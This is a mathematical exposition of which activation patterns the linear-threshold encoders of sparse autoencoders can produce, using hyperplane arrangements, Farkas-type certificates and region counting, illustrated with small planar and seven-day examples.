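# Which activation patterns a linear-threshold sparse encoder can produce: the hyperplane-arrangement view

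## What does it mean for a latent to fire on one side of a hyperplane?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Its input is a vector x in R^d, which contains the d numbers that one layer of the larger network produces at one moment, for instance while it processes one word. Its hidden layer has n units, called latents, where n is larger than d, often many times larger. The autoencoder is called sparse because most latents output zero on any one input. Each latent has a direction in R^d, and the autoencoder's output is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents, plus a constant vector. Training pushes this output toward x.

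Sparse autoencoders have more latents than dimensions because of how language models appear to store information. Individual neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated concepts. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a common explanation called the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions by using a separate direction for each, and the overlap between directions does little harm because few concepts are present at once. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover all of these directions and identify the few in use for each input. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B.

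For each latent, the encoder computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the input x plus a constant. It then converts the scores into activations that are zero or positive. The decoder reconstructs x by summing the latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Training usually minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on either the total size of the activations or the number of active latents.

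Concepts in data can imply or exclude one another. A word that begins with "st" also begins with "s", and a date that falls on a Monday does not fall on a Tuesday. Latents that stand for such concepts should keep these relations, but the encoder turns each latent on or off using only that latent's own score. Sparse coding, the older method that sparse autoencoders approximate, chooses all the coefficients for an input jointly by solving an optimisation problem. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the autoencoder as replacing that optimisation with a single hidden layer. Any coordination between latents must therefore come from the placement of their weights and thresholds, or from the data.

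There is some evidence that the coordination often fails. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, using tokens labelled by their opening letters so that the labels nest exactly. They matched each label with the most selective latent that fires on 70% of that label's tokens. Of 58,104 nested pairs of labels, only 0.8% had matching latents that nested in the same way. This figure overstates how often the coordination fails, because in 39% of the pairs the two labels had merged, leaving no separate pair of latents to compare. But in another 29%, the two latents' sets of inputs did not nest.

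### From a score to a halfspace

Write w_i for the weight vector of latent i, which is row i of the encoder's weight matrix, and w_i·x for its dot product with the input. In the most common encoders latent i fires exactly when

w_i·x > t_i

for some fixed number t_i, its threshold.

The simplest case is an encoder with rectified linear units (ReLU), which turn negative numbers into zero. Latent i outputs max(0, w_i·x + b_i), where b_i is a learned bias. It fires when w_i·x > −b_i, so its threshold is t_i = −b_i. Many implementations first subtract a learned vector c from the input, which only moves the threshold to w_i·c − b_i.

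A JumpReLU encoder has an additional learned cutoff θ_i > 0 for each latent. The latent outputs its full score w_i·x + b_i if that score exceeds θ_i, and zero otherwise, so it fires when w_i·x exceeds t_i = θ_i − b_i. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the cutoff because lowering b_i in a ReLU encoder silences a latent on inputs where it should be off, but also shrinks its output everywhere else. The cutoff doesn't add any new firing patterns, because a ReLU latent with bias b_i − θ_i fires on exactly the same inputs. Training may still arrive at different thresholds in the two designs.

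Gated encoders compute two scores per latent, one for whether it is on and one for how strongly. In the main version, the two scores share a direction because the second weight vector is the first multiplied by a positive number e^r. Let s = w_i·(x − c) be the shared dot product. The latent outputs something positive when s + b_gate > 0 and e^r·s + b_mag > 0. Both conditions are lower bounds on s, so the latent fires when s exceeds the larger of −b_gate and −e^(−r)·b_mag. Because this is a single threshold, Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat the shared-direction encoder as a JumpReLU encoder in another notation. If the two weight vectors point in different directions, the latent fires on a wedge between two hyperplanes and the single-threshold description fails. The shared version performed slightly better in their ablation, so we lose little by setting the other aside. The description also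 fails for TopK encoders, which keep only the k highest scores and are covered in a later section.

The equation w_i·x = t_i describes a hyperplane: a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3, and in general a flat set of dimension d − 1. It is perpendicular to w_i and lies at distance |t_i|/‖w_i‖ from the origin. The inputs with w_i·x > t_i fill the side towards which w_i points. This halfspace is the latent's firing region, H_i. Inputs exactly on the hyperplane count as off, which is a convention, as Hinz and van de Geer (2021), in *Deep ReLU Programming*, note for ReLU networks generally. (A latent whose weights are all zero has no hyperplane. It fires always or never.)

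Because a latent fires on a halfspace, if it fires on two inputs, it also fires on every input on the straight line between them. The same holds for inputs on which it does not fire. The firing region is also unbounded, since moving from an active input in the direction w_i never switches the latent off. A single latent therefore cannot pick out a cluster of data with other clusters all around it, although several latents together may do so. Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on clusters in the plane and measured the match between latents and clusters by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed points and false positives. For a cluster at the edge of the data, one latent could reach an F1 of 1. For a surrounded cluster, with an average of nine latents active per input, one latent scored 0.405, and the inputs on which seven chosen latents all fired scored 0.887.

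This geometry predates sparse autoencoders. A unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold is a perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s. The question of which sets of units can fire together comes more from neuroscience. Curto (2016), in *What Can Topology Tell Us About the Neural Code?*, surveys research on neural codes, which list the groups of neurons that fire together, such as the place cells that fire when a rat is in a particular spot. She points out that in a network with one input layer and one output layer, the code comes from hyperplanes that divide the set of non-negative inputs. Machine-learning theorists encountered the same arrangements when they counted the regions into which ReLU networks divide their inputs, in papers such as *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation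 Patterns* (2019).

### Patterns and codes

The activation pattern of an input is the set of latents that fire on it. With n latents there are 2^n conceivable patterns. An input produces the pattern P if it satisfies n inequalities: w_i·x > t_i for every latent i in P, and w_j·x ≤ t_j for every latent j outside P. The region of P is the intersection of the firing regions of the latents in P with the complements of all the other firing regions. This region is convex, so it cannot consist of disconnected pieces. It can also be empty, in which case no input produces P. For known weights and thresholds, linear programming can determine whether the region is empty.

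The code of an encoder is the set of all patterns that occur as the input ranges over a stated domain X, which may be all of R^d, a ball, a cone or just the data. In *Hyperplane Neural Codes and the Polar Complex*, Itskov, Kunin and Rosen (2018) define the code this way for halfspaces and any open convex domain, and ask which sets of patterns can arise from a one-layer network.

Accidental alignments of hyperplanes can produce a pattern that occurs at only one point. Suppose three latents in the plane fire when a + b > 0, when a − b > 0 and when a > 0, where (a, b) is the input. All three lines pass through the origin, and six patterns occur. If the third latent instead fires when a < 0, seven patterns occur. Six are the earlier patterns with the third latent's state reversed. In the seventh, all three latents are off, which happens only at the origin, where all three scores exactly equal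 their thresholds. Small changes to the weights can remove such a pattern. Mathematicians exclude these cases by assuming general position, which means that any d encoder rows are linearly independent and no more than d hyperplanes meet at a point. Under this assumption, every pattern that occurs on R^d occupies a region of positive volume.

For example, an encoder with input (a, b) might have three latents with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and thresholds 1, 1 and 1.5. Latent 1 fires when a > 1, latent 2 when b > 1, and latent 3 when a + b > 1.5. The three boundary lines cross in pairs at (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so they are in general position.

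| Latents on | Conditions | An input with this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| none | a ≤ 1, b ≤ 1, a + b ≤ 1.5 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | a > 1, b ≤ 1, a + b ≤ 1.5 | (1.2, 0) |
| 2 | a ≤ 1, b > 1, a + b ≤ 1.5 | (0, 1.2) |
| 3 | a ≤ 1, b ≤ 1, a + b > 1.5 | (0.9, 0.9) |
| 1, 3 | a > 1, b ≤ 1, a + b > 1.5 | (2, 0) |
| 2, 3 | a ≤ 1, b > 1, a + b > 1.5 | (0, 2) |
| 1, 2, 3 | a > 1, b > 1, a + b > 1.5 | (2, 2) |
| 1, 2 | a > 1, b > 1, a + b ≤ 1.5 | impossible |

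Seven of the eight conceivable patterns occur. Latents 1 and 2 never fire without latent 3, because two numbers above 1 add up to more than 2, and latent 3's threshold is only 1.5. This holds even though no latent's output feeds into any other.

The rule depends on the thresholds. If latent 3 has threshold 2.5 instead of 1.5, the input (1.1, 1.1) turns on only latents 1 and 2. Seven patterns are still possible, but the missing one is now latent 3 on its own, because two numbers that are each at most 1 cannot sum to more than 2.5.

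### Rules, enforced and inherited

Under an exclusion rule, two or more given latents never fire together on the domain. Under an implication rule, whenever all the latents in a set A fire, at least one latent in a set B fires too. Both are statements about how firing regions overlap. The implication from A to B holds on X when the part of X where all the latents in A fire lies inside the union of the firing regions of the latents in B:

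X ∩ (intersection of H_i for i in A) ⊆ (union of H_j for j in B).

If B is empty, the union on the right is empty, so the left side must be empty too, and the rule is an exclusion. In the planar example with the original thresholds, the rule is H_1 ∩ H_2 ⊆ H_3. *The neural ring* (Curto, Itskov and colleagues, 2012) uses relations of this form to describe neural codes, and builds an algebra that extracts a minimal list of them from any code. It requires A and B to have no members in common, since otherwise the relation is true of any sets. It also allows A to be empty, in which case the left side is the whole domain and the relation means that at least one latent in B is on for every input.

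A code and its complete list of rules determine each other. If A has p members and B has q, the rule from A to B removes every pattern that contains all of A and none of B, which is 2^(n−p−q) of the 2^n possible patterns. A single exclusion between two latents removes a quarter of them. Conversely, each missing pattern P gives the rule that if every latent in P fires, at least one latent outside P also fires.

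Records of which latents fire together are less informative. In the planar example, all three latents fire on (2, 2), so every pair fires together somewhere, and a list of jointly active sets would show no restriction. We can detect the implication only by checking whether latents 1 and 2 ever fire *without* latent 3.

Whether a rule holds also depends on the domain, and it can hold for two different reasons. Suppose the three latents keep their original thresholds and all the data lie in two tight clumps, around (2, 0) and (0, 2). The first clump activates latents 1 and 3, and the second activates latents 2 and 3. Latents 1 and 2 never fire together on these data, but only because no data fall where their firing regions overlap, in the quadrant above and to the right of (1, 1). We call this exclusion an inherited rule because it depends on where the data lie. Adding an activation from one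 clump to an activation from the other would break it, since the sum would land near (2, 2) and switch on both latents. The implication from latents 1 and 2 to latent 3 is an enforced rule, because it follows from the weights and thresholds on the whole stated domain, here the plane.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction when they evaluate each firing region twice, once on the data and once on the whole input space. They warn that a set of latents can pick out a concept perfectly on the data and still include large empty regions outside the data. We can find the difference between the two rules above by inspecting the weights, but not by collecting more data from the same source, because neither rule ever fails on such data.

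Whether geometry enforces a rule depends on the domain of inputs. Among inputs of length at most 1.4, geometry alone prevents latents 1 and 2 from firing together, because any input with both coordinates above 1 is longer than that. Enlarging the domain can add patterns to the code but never remove any, so it can break a rule but never establish one. A rule that holds on all of R^d therefore holds on every smaller domain.

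## Which exclusions and implications can hold for every possible input?

If an encoder could receive any vector in R^d, every exclusion or implication would have to come from its weights and thresholds, because the inputs would have no gaps. No language model produces activations this varied. *A No-Go Theorem for One-Layer Feedforward Networks* (Giusti and Itskov, 2013) similarly allows the inputs to its model neurons to take every non-negative value. It illustrates the reason with a relay network, in which each output neuron copies one input neuron. If its inputs are suitably restricted, a relay network can produce any code, even though the network does nothing to shape that code.

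### Rules between two latents

Multiplying a row and its threshold by the same positive number leaves the firing region unchanged, so we can assume that every non-zero row has length 1. Two latents have four possible combinations: both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on. A rule between them forbids at least one of these combinations.

If w_1 and w_2 are not parallel, all four on/off combinations of the two latents occur. Both latents are on at any x that satisfies w_1·x = t_1 + 1 and w_2·x = t_2 + 1. Such an x always exists because two equations with non-parallel rows have a common solution for any right-hand sides. Replacing +1 with −1 in a latent's equation gives an input where that latent is off. An exclusion or implication between two latents therefore requires parallel rows, so either w_2 = w_1 or w_2 = −w_1.

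In both cases, whether each latent fires depends only on the score s = w_1·x. If the rows are opposite, latent 1 fires when s > t_1, and latent 2 fires when −s > t_2, which means s < −t_2. Both fire when t_1 < s < −t_2, which is impossible exactly when t_1 + t_2 ≥ 0. If the sum of the thresholds is negative, the two firing regions overlap and together cover the whole space, so at least one latent is always on. If the rows are equal, each latent fires when s exceeds its threshold, so the latent with the higher threshold fires only when the other does.

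| Rule | Combination that never occurs | Rows | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 exclude each other | both on | w_2 = −w_1 | t_1 + t_2 ≥ 0 |
| 1 implies 2 | 1 on, 2 off | w_2 = w_1 | t_1 ≥ t_2 |
| 2 implies 1 | 2 on, 1 off | w_2 = w_1 | t_2 ≥ t_1 |
| at least one is on | both off | w_2 = −w_1 | t_1 + t_2 < 0 |

If two latents each imply the other, they always fire together. Their thresholds are equal and their boundaries coincide. In a ReLU encoder, their activations are proportional on every input, so the second latent adds no information.

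These conditions are too strict for most of the relations that people would like latents to respect. Take exclusion first. Three latents can never be pairwise exclusive on R^d. If latent 1 excludes both latent 2 and latent 3, then w_2 and w_3 both equal −w_1, so they equal each other, and every input far enough in that direction switches on latents 2 and 3 together. A latent for Monday could exclude a latent for Tuesday everywhere. If it also excluded a latent for Wednesday, one of those two would fire whenever the other did, which is nearly the opposite of what the calendar requires. (Three latents can exclude one another on a smaller convex domain, as in an example by Itskov and colleagues.)

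The same problem arises when two sibling latents imply a common parent. Words that begin with "st" and words that begin with "sh" all begin with "s". If latents for "st" and "sh" both implied a latent for "s" on all of R^d, all three would share one row and differ only in their thresholds, so either "st" would imply "sh" or the reverse. Exact pairwise implications can therefore form chains of any length, but not a tree in which two separate children have the same parent. Zhang and colleagues looked for nested latents by comparing the latents' sets of tokens, and that kind of nesting doesn't need parallel rows.

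### Nearly opposite rows

When two rows are almost opposite, their latents come close to excluding each other, but some inputs still activate both. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between two unit rows, and suppose both latents have the same threshold t > 0. Each latent alone begins to fire at distance t from the origin. The nearest point at which both scores reach t is t(w_1 + w_2)/(1 + ρ), which is t·√(2/(1 + ρ)) from the origin. This distance grows without limit as ρ approaches −1, but it is finite for every ρ > −1. If t is zero, the inputs that activate both latents form a thin wedge that starts at the origin.

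*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model, a small network with known features, in which two pairs of features pointed in nearly opposite directions, with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. If two latents had rows with a cosine of −0.9998 and equal positive thresholds, the nearest input that made both fire would be about 100 times as far from the origin as the nearest input that made either fire alone. The better of the two sparse autoencoders in that work instead had a single latent for each pair. That latent's axis matched both features almost perfectly, but it fired for one and never for the other, because a latent fires on only one side of its hyperplane, so covering both ends of an axis takes two latents.

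Autoencoders trained on language models contain such pairs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined dense latents, which fire on a large share of inputs, and found many pairs with nearly opposite encoder rows and nearly opposite decoder directions. It scores each latent by multiplying the cosine between its encoder row and another latent's by the cosine between their decoder directions, then taking the maximum over all other latents. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of inputs scored above 0.9, which for an opposed pair means that both cosines are below −0.9. The paper interprets each pair as two latents that together represent one line.

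This is probably the closest that trained autoencoders come to enforcing an exclusion between two latents, but it can still fall some way short. At a cosine of −0.9, the rows are about 26 degrees from exactly opposite, and with equal positive thresholds the two latents can fire together starting at only 4.5 times the distance at which each starts to fire.

### A test for any rule

Rules among more than two latents do not need parallel rows. In the planar example of the previous section, latent 3 is active whenever latents 1 and 2 both are, although the three rows point in different directions. The proof adds two inequalities, and every rule that an encoder enforces on R^d has a proof of this kind.

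The rule from A to B holds when the inequalities

w_i·x > t_i for every i in A, and w_j·x ≤ t_j for every j in B

have no common solution. Choose a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 for each latent in A, with at least one of them positive, and a multiplier μ_j ≥ 0 for each latent in B. Multiply each inequality by its multiplier and add up the two groups separately. Writing Σ_A and Σ_B for sums over A and B, any input that satisfied all the inequalities would also satisfy

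(Σ_A λ_i w_i)·x > Σ_A λ_i t_i and (Σ_B μ_j w_j)·x ≤ Σ_B μ_j t_j.

Now suppose the multipliers meet two conditions:

Σ_A λ_i w_i = Σ_B μ_j w_j and Σ_A λ_i t_i ≥ Σ_B μ_j t_j.

Because the weighted rows agree, the two left-hand sides are equal for every x. Their common value would have to be greater than the sum of A's weighted thresholds and no greater than the sum of B's. No input can satisfy both conditions, because B's sum is no larger than A's, so the rule holds. The multipliers are a certificate of the rule, which anyone can check by addition.

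The latents in B may also cover the whole space by themselves, so that "all of B off" is impossible regardless of A. The certificate then uses only B, with weights μ_j satisfying Σ_B μ_j w_j = 0 and Σ_B μ_j t_j < 0. Adding the conditions for being off with these weights would give 0 ≤ a negative number. This is the only possible kind of certificate when A is empty.

A certificate proves a rule, and every true rule has one, though the second fact is harder to prove. In 1902 Farkas published the basic version, now known as Farkas' lemma, for inequalities that allow equality. An encoder needs both kinds of inequality, because "on" is strict and "off" allows equality. Motzkin's 1936 thesis covers this mixed case (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Motzkin transposition theorem*). *Farkas' Lemma and Motzkin's Transposition Theorem* (Bottesch, Haslbeck and Thiemann, 2019) gives a computer-checked proof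 of both results, based on the simplex algorithm, which either finds a solution to a set of linear constraints or detects that there is none. So for any proposed rule, there is either an input that breaks it or a list of multipliers that proves it, but never both.

When all the thresholds are zero, the test for exclusion reduces to a theorem Gordan published in 1873. The latents in a group never all fire together if and only if some non-negative combination of their rows, with at least one positive multiplier, equals the zero vector. For example, three rows of equal length in the plane at 120 degrees to each other add up to zero, so their three scores add up to zero on every input and cannot all be positive. Any two of these latents fire together on some input, so three latents can be jointly exclusive on R^d even when no two of them are.

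### Moving one threshold in the planar example

The planar example has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so w_1 + w_2 = w_3, and the weighted rows match when all three multipliers are 1. The thresholds of latents 1 and 2 add up to 2, so the certificate proves that latents 1 and 2 imply latent 3 whenever t_3 ≤ 2, which includes the original value of 1.5.

We can test whether latent 3 implies latent 1 or latent 2 by keeping the same multipliers and exchanging the two groups. The threshold condition becomes t_3 ≥ 2, which is true at t_3 = 2.5, so the implication holds. A certificate is a linear relation among the rows, and the only such relation here, apart from its multiples, is w_1 + w_2 − w_3 = 0. So at any value of t_3, the only other possible rules are those that follow by adding latents to A or B.

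Changing t_3 can change which rule holds. At t_3 = 1.5, latent 3 fires alone for inputs in a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). As t_3 rises, the line a + b = t_3 moves outward and the triangle shrinks. It vanishes at t_3 = 2, where the three lines meet at (1, 1), so both rules hold and latent 3 never fires alone, nor do latents 1 and 2 fire together without it. Above 2, latents 1 and 2 fire without latent 3 in a new triangle on the other side of (1, 1). At t_3 = 2.5, its corners are at (1, 1), (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5). At least one of the two rules holds whatever the thresholds are.

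The rows determine what form the rule can take. If latent 3 had the row (−1, −1), the relation would be w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0. All its coefficients have the same sign, so all three latents would belong in the same group. They would never all fire together if t_1 + t_2 + t_3 ≥ 0, and at least one of them would fire on every input if the sum were negative.

Mathematicians study such sign patterns as oriented matroids, which record the signs of the coefficients in linear relations among vectors but not their sizes. *Oriented Matroids and Combinatorial Neural Codes* (Kunin, Lienkaemper and Rosen, 2020) compares the minimal rules of a code with the signed circuits of an oriented matroid, which correspond to linear relations that contain no smaller relation. Both allow elimination. If one rule has latent e in its conclusion and another has e among its conditions, the two combine into a rule without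 e. For example, "1 and 2 imply 3" and "3 and 4 imply 5" combine into "1, 2 and 4 imply 5". For a linear-threshold encoder, this amounts to scaling the two certificates so that latent e cancels, then adding them.

### How many latents a rule needs

Every certificate is a linear relation among encoder rows, so no rule constrains latents whose rows are linearly independent, whatever their thresholds. This can also be shown directly. For any on/off pattern of k such latents, independence guarantees an input x with w_i·x = t_i + 1 for each latent that should be on and w_i·x = t_i − 1 for each that should be off, so all 2^k patterns occur. Itskov and colleagues use the same fact in one of their proofs.

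These patterns do not require extreme inputs. If k rows are mutually perpendicular and all the thresholds equal t > 0, an input just over t√k from the origin can make all k latents fire together. For 100 latents, that is ten times the distance at which one latent begins to fire.

In general position any d rows are linearly independent, so a relation needs at least d + 1 rows. Every rule on R^d therefore involves at least d + 1 latents, counting A and B together.

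Any set of d + 1 latents obeys one rule. Their rows lie in a d-dimensional space, so they satisfy a relation Σ c_i w_i = 0 whose coefficients c_i are not all zero. None of the coefficients is zero, because a zero coefficient would leave a relation among d or fewer rows. The relation is unique up to scaling, since subtracting a suitable multiple of one relation from a different one would cancel a coefficient. Let T = Σ c_i t_i. If T were zero, all d + 1 hyperplanes would pass through a single point, which general position rules out. We can therefore make T positive by reversing the signs of all the c_i if necessary. Let A contain the latents with positive coefficients and B those with negative coefficients. The absolute values of the coefficients then form a certificate that the pattern with all of A on and all of B off never occurs.

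Every other pattern on these latents occurs. A second missing pattern would require its own certificate, but the only other relation available is the same one with its signs reversed, which makes T negative. Each set of d + 1 latents therefore misses exactly one of its 2^(d+1) patterns. In the plane, d + 1 = 3, so three latents produce seven of the eight patterns, as in the example.

The number of impossible patterns depends on the thresholds. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023) uses the same condition on the rows for classifiers that assign many labels at once from a short vector. These classifiers compare every score with zero, so all their hyperplanes pass through the origin and T is always zero. Ignoring inputs that lie exactly on a boundary, each set of d + 1 labels then has two impossible patterns, which differ in every label. With thresholds in general position, one of the two becomes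 possible.

### What this means at the width of a language model

Activations have 768 dimensions at each layer of GPT-2 small and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. For an autoencoder in general position, any rule that holds on the whole space must therefore involve at least 769 latents in GPT-2 small and 2,305 in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 small, seven latents for the days of the week can take all 128 combinations somewhere in R^768, including the one in which every day is on. If all the inputs lay in a subspace of r dimensions, the same results would hold with r in place of d, provided the projections of the rows onto that subspace were in general position, because only those projections affect the scores.

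Large exclusions have no practical effect on a sparse code. An enforced exclusion needs at least d + 1 latents that never all fire together, and an autoencoder that activates about 100 latents per input would not come near to activating them all. Implications can restrict sparse patterns. For example, a rule with one latent in A and 768 in B requires at least one of the 768 to fire whenever the latent in A does. Such a rule is of little help to someone who wants "st" to imply "s".

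General position is an assumption about the weights that an encoder can violate. A designer could make two latents share their weights so that w_2 = −w_1, and the exclusion would then hold for every input if the thresholds allowed it. When training adjusts each row separately, nothing keeps two rows exactly parallel. In R^768 a row can tilt in 767 independent directions, and even the smallest tilt breaks a pairwise rule. Small changes to the thresholds usually leave the rule intact, because it only requires them to satisfy an inequality.

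Rules among d + 1 latents in general position are more robust. Their coefficients and T are all non-zero and change continuously with the weights, so a small enough change in the weights leaves every sign the same. Itskov and colleagues restrict much of their theory to arrangements that are stable in this sense. In the planar example, changing the third row from (1, 1) to (1, 0.9) gives w_3 = w_1 + 0.9·w_2. The weighted thresholds of latents 1 and 2 then add up to 1.9, still above 1.5, so latents 1 and 2 still imply latent 3. But any tilt, however small, breaks an exclusion between two latents with equal positive thresholds. With a tilt of one degree, the two latents fire together only on inputs at least about 115 times as far from the origin as the nearest point where either begins to fire.

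## How many patterns can an encoder produce, and can every sparse one be among them?

When the hyperplanes are in general position, any d + 1 latents can produce all but one of their 2^(d+1) patterns. When n is much larger than d, these missing patterns together rule out nearly all of the 2^n conceivable patterns. The placement of the hyperplanes affects which patterns remain, but their number depends only on n and d.

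### Counting the regions

Let r(n, d) be the number of regions into which n hyperplanes in general position divide R^d. Each region corresponds to one pattern, so r(n, d) is also the size of the code. To calculate it, take one hyperplane h away and put it back. Without h there are r(n − 1, d) regions. The other hyperplanes cut h itself into pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two, so putting h back adds one region per piece. Since h is a flat space of dimension d − 1 crossed by n − 1 hyperplanes, it has r(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. This gives

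r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1).

*Time to Spike?* (2025) uses the same step to count regions for spiking neural networks, where the hyperplanes come in parallel families. In the planar example, the first two lines make four regions. They cut the third line into three pieces, each of which adds a region, for a total of seven.

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and a space of dimension zero is a single point, which also counts as one region. From these starting values the recursion gives

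r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i latents out of n. The sum satisfies the recursion because C(n, i) = C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1). For n = 3 and d = 2 it is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

If all the thresholds are zero, every hyperplane passes through the origin and there are fewer regions. To count them, pick one latent and look at the inputs where its score is exactly 1. These form a flat slice of dimension d − 1, which the other n − 1 hyperplanes cut into r(n − 1, d − 1) regions. Every region on the latent's active side is a cone that meets the slice once, and the inactive side is a mirror image. The total is therefore

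2·[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + ... + C(n − 1, d − 1)],

which is 2·(1 + 2) = 6 for three latents in the plane. Thomas Cover published this count in 1965. He was studying the reverse problem, in which one hyperplane moves and the n points that it separates stay fixed. Machine-learning theorists still use it that way, as in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks* (2026). Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, state it as an upper bound with the rank of the data in place of d.

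*Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, by Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, points out that thresholds add less freedom than an extra dimension would. In R^3, three latents without thresholds can produce all eight patterns.

### Counting rules out no sparse pattern

An autoencoder for GPT-2 small (d = 768) might have 32 latents per dimension, or n = 24,576 in total. Its encoder can produce about 2^4924 of the 2^24576 possible patterns. A pattern chosen by tossing a coin for each latent would almost certainly not be one of them.

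However, sparse patterns are a tiny minority of the conceivable ones. There are only about 2^349 ways to choose 32 active latents from 24,576, far fewer than the number of patterns the encoder can produce. More generally, r(n, d) is also the number of sets that contain at most d of the n latents, so counting cannot rule out any pattern with up to d latents on.

An encoder can produce at least as many patterns as there are sparse ones and still miss some of the sparse ones. In the planar example, the number of patterns equals the number of sets with at most two latents, yet the set containing only latents 1 and 2 never occurs. Zhang and colleagues bound the number of concepts an autoencoder can represent by counting the sets of latents that could stand for a concept, and they similarly caution that different sets may not have different firing regions.

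### Seven days in two dimensions

Some hyperplane arrangements can produce every sparse pattern in few dimensions. In the simplest case, where each latent only needs to be able to fire alone, two dimensions are enough for any number of latents.

In a two-dimensional example, seven latents, one for each day of the week, have rows spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each latent has threshold 1. Neighbouring rows are about 51 degrees apart, so an input of length R in Monday's direction gives Monday's latent a score of R and the latents for Sunday and Tuesday a score of about 0.62·R each. If R is between 1 and 1.6, only Monday's latent fires.

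Seven lines in general position divide the plane into 1 + 7 + 21 = 29 regions. Here the 29 patterns are "all off" and the 28 runs of one, two, three or four consecutive days. Every day can fire alone, but Monday and Wednesday can fire together only if Tuesday fires too. The certificate for this rule is w_Mon + w_Wed = 1.25·w_Tue, because Monday's and Wednesday's thresholds add up to 2, which is more than 1.25 times Tuesday's threshold of 1.

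### Why 2k dimensions and a threshold are enough

Two more dimensions remove that rule and make every pair of days reachable. In general, 2k dimensions and a positive threshold suffice for every pattern with at most k latents on, however large n is. To see this, assign latent i an angle φ_i, different for each latent, and give it the row

w_i = (cos φ_i, sin φ_i, cos 2φ_i, sin 2φ_i, ..., cos kφ_i, sin kφ_i).

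The score w_i·x is then the value at φ_i of a trigonometric polynomial p(φ) of degree at most k, whose coefficients are the coordinates of x. By choosing x, we can obtain any such polynomial whose average over the circle is zero.

Let S be the set of at most k latents that should fire. Multiply together one factor for each latent in S:

q(φ) = product of (1 − cos(φ − φ_s)) for s in S.

Each factor is zero at its own angle φ_s and positive elsewhere, so q is zero at the chosen latents' angles and positive at all the others. Its degree is at most k. Let δ > 0 be smaller than both the average of q and its value at every unchosen latent. Then δ − q(φ) is positive at the chosen latents' angles and negative at the others, and its average is a negative number, −a. Adding a gives a function p with average zero that exceeds a at the chosen latents and at no others. If the common threshold is a, the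 coefficients of p are the input x we want. For any other positive threshold t, the input is (t/a)x.

For the seven days in four dimensions, we can choose Monday and Wednesday. If p is the average of q minus q, the latents for these two days score 0.89, Tuesday's scores 0.75, and the rest score at most 0.17. With a threshold of 0.8, only the latents for Monday and Wednesday fire.

Evenly spaced angles are only one option. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez give a general condition for an encoder with zero thresholds and 2k + 1 columns in its weight matrix. The extra column replaces the threshold, and in the construction above it would be a column of ones. The maximal minors of the weight matrix are the determinants of the square matrices formed by any 2k + 1 of its rows, kept in order. If all of these minors are non-zero and have the same sign, every pattern with at most k latents on occurs.

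Their proof represents a pattern as a sequence of pluses and minuses in row order and counts the sign changes. A theorem from Gantmakher and Kreĭn's work on vibrating mechanical systems shows that no input to such a matrix produces more than 2k changes. The number of sequences with at most 2k changes equals Cover's count for n latents in 2k + 1 dimensions, so all of them must occur. Turning on one latent creates at most two changes, one on each side of it, so a pattern with k latents on has at most 2k changes and therefore occurs.

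Fewer than 2k dimensions are not enough to produce every sparse pattern. Suppose d = 2k − 1 and take any 2k + 1 latents. The conditions Σ c_i w_i = 0 and Σ c_i t_i = 0 are 2k equations in 2k + 1 unknowns, so they have a solution in which the coefficients are not all zero. If some coefficients are positive and others negative, the two groups of latents have equal weighted thresholds, and the certificate works in both directions. The smaller group has at most k latents, and they cannot all fire unless some latent in the larger group does too. In general position, 2k + 2 latents always contain a set of 2k + 1 whose coefficients have both signs. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, restate an older theorem that does not assume general position. By that theorem, once n is at least 3k + 1, an encoder without thresholds needs 2k + 1 columns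 to produce even just the patterns with exactly k latents on.

### Full sparse reach leaves no small rules

In a rule of the form "whenever all of A fire, at least one of B fires", A is the premise. An encoder produces every k-active pattern exactly when no rule whose premise has k or fewer latents holds for it. This is true on any input domain, because a rule with premise A excludes the pattern in which only the latents in A are on, and a missing pattern P gives a rule with premise P.

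An exclusion between two latents is a rule with two latents in its premise and an empty B. An encoder that can produce every pattern of up to two active latents therefore cannot enforce any such exclusion. An implication such as "st" to "s" has only one latent in its premise, so even requiring that each latent can fire alone rules it out. In the seven-day example in the plane, each day can fire alone, and the shortest premise has two latents.

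Being able to produce every sparse pattern isn't always desirable. For example, someone may want the Monday and Tuesday latents never to fire together, which rules out every pattern containing both. Excluding one such pair removes only about one in 600,000 of the supports of size 32 in the GPT-2 example, and no counting argument shows that the encoder must lose other supports as well. For the exclusion to hold on all of R^d, however, the two latents' encoder rows must be exactly opposite.

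### The regions can be extremely thin

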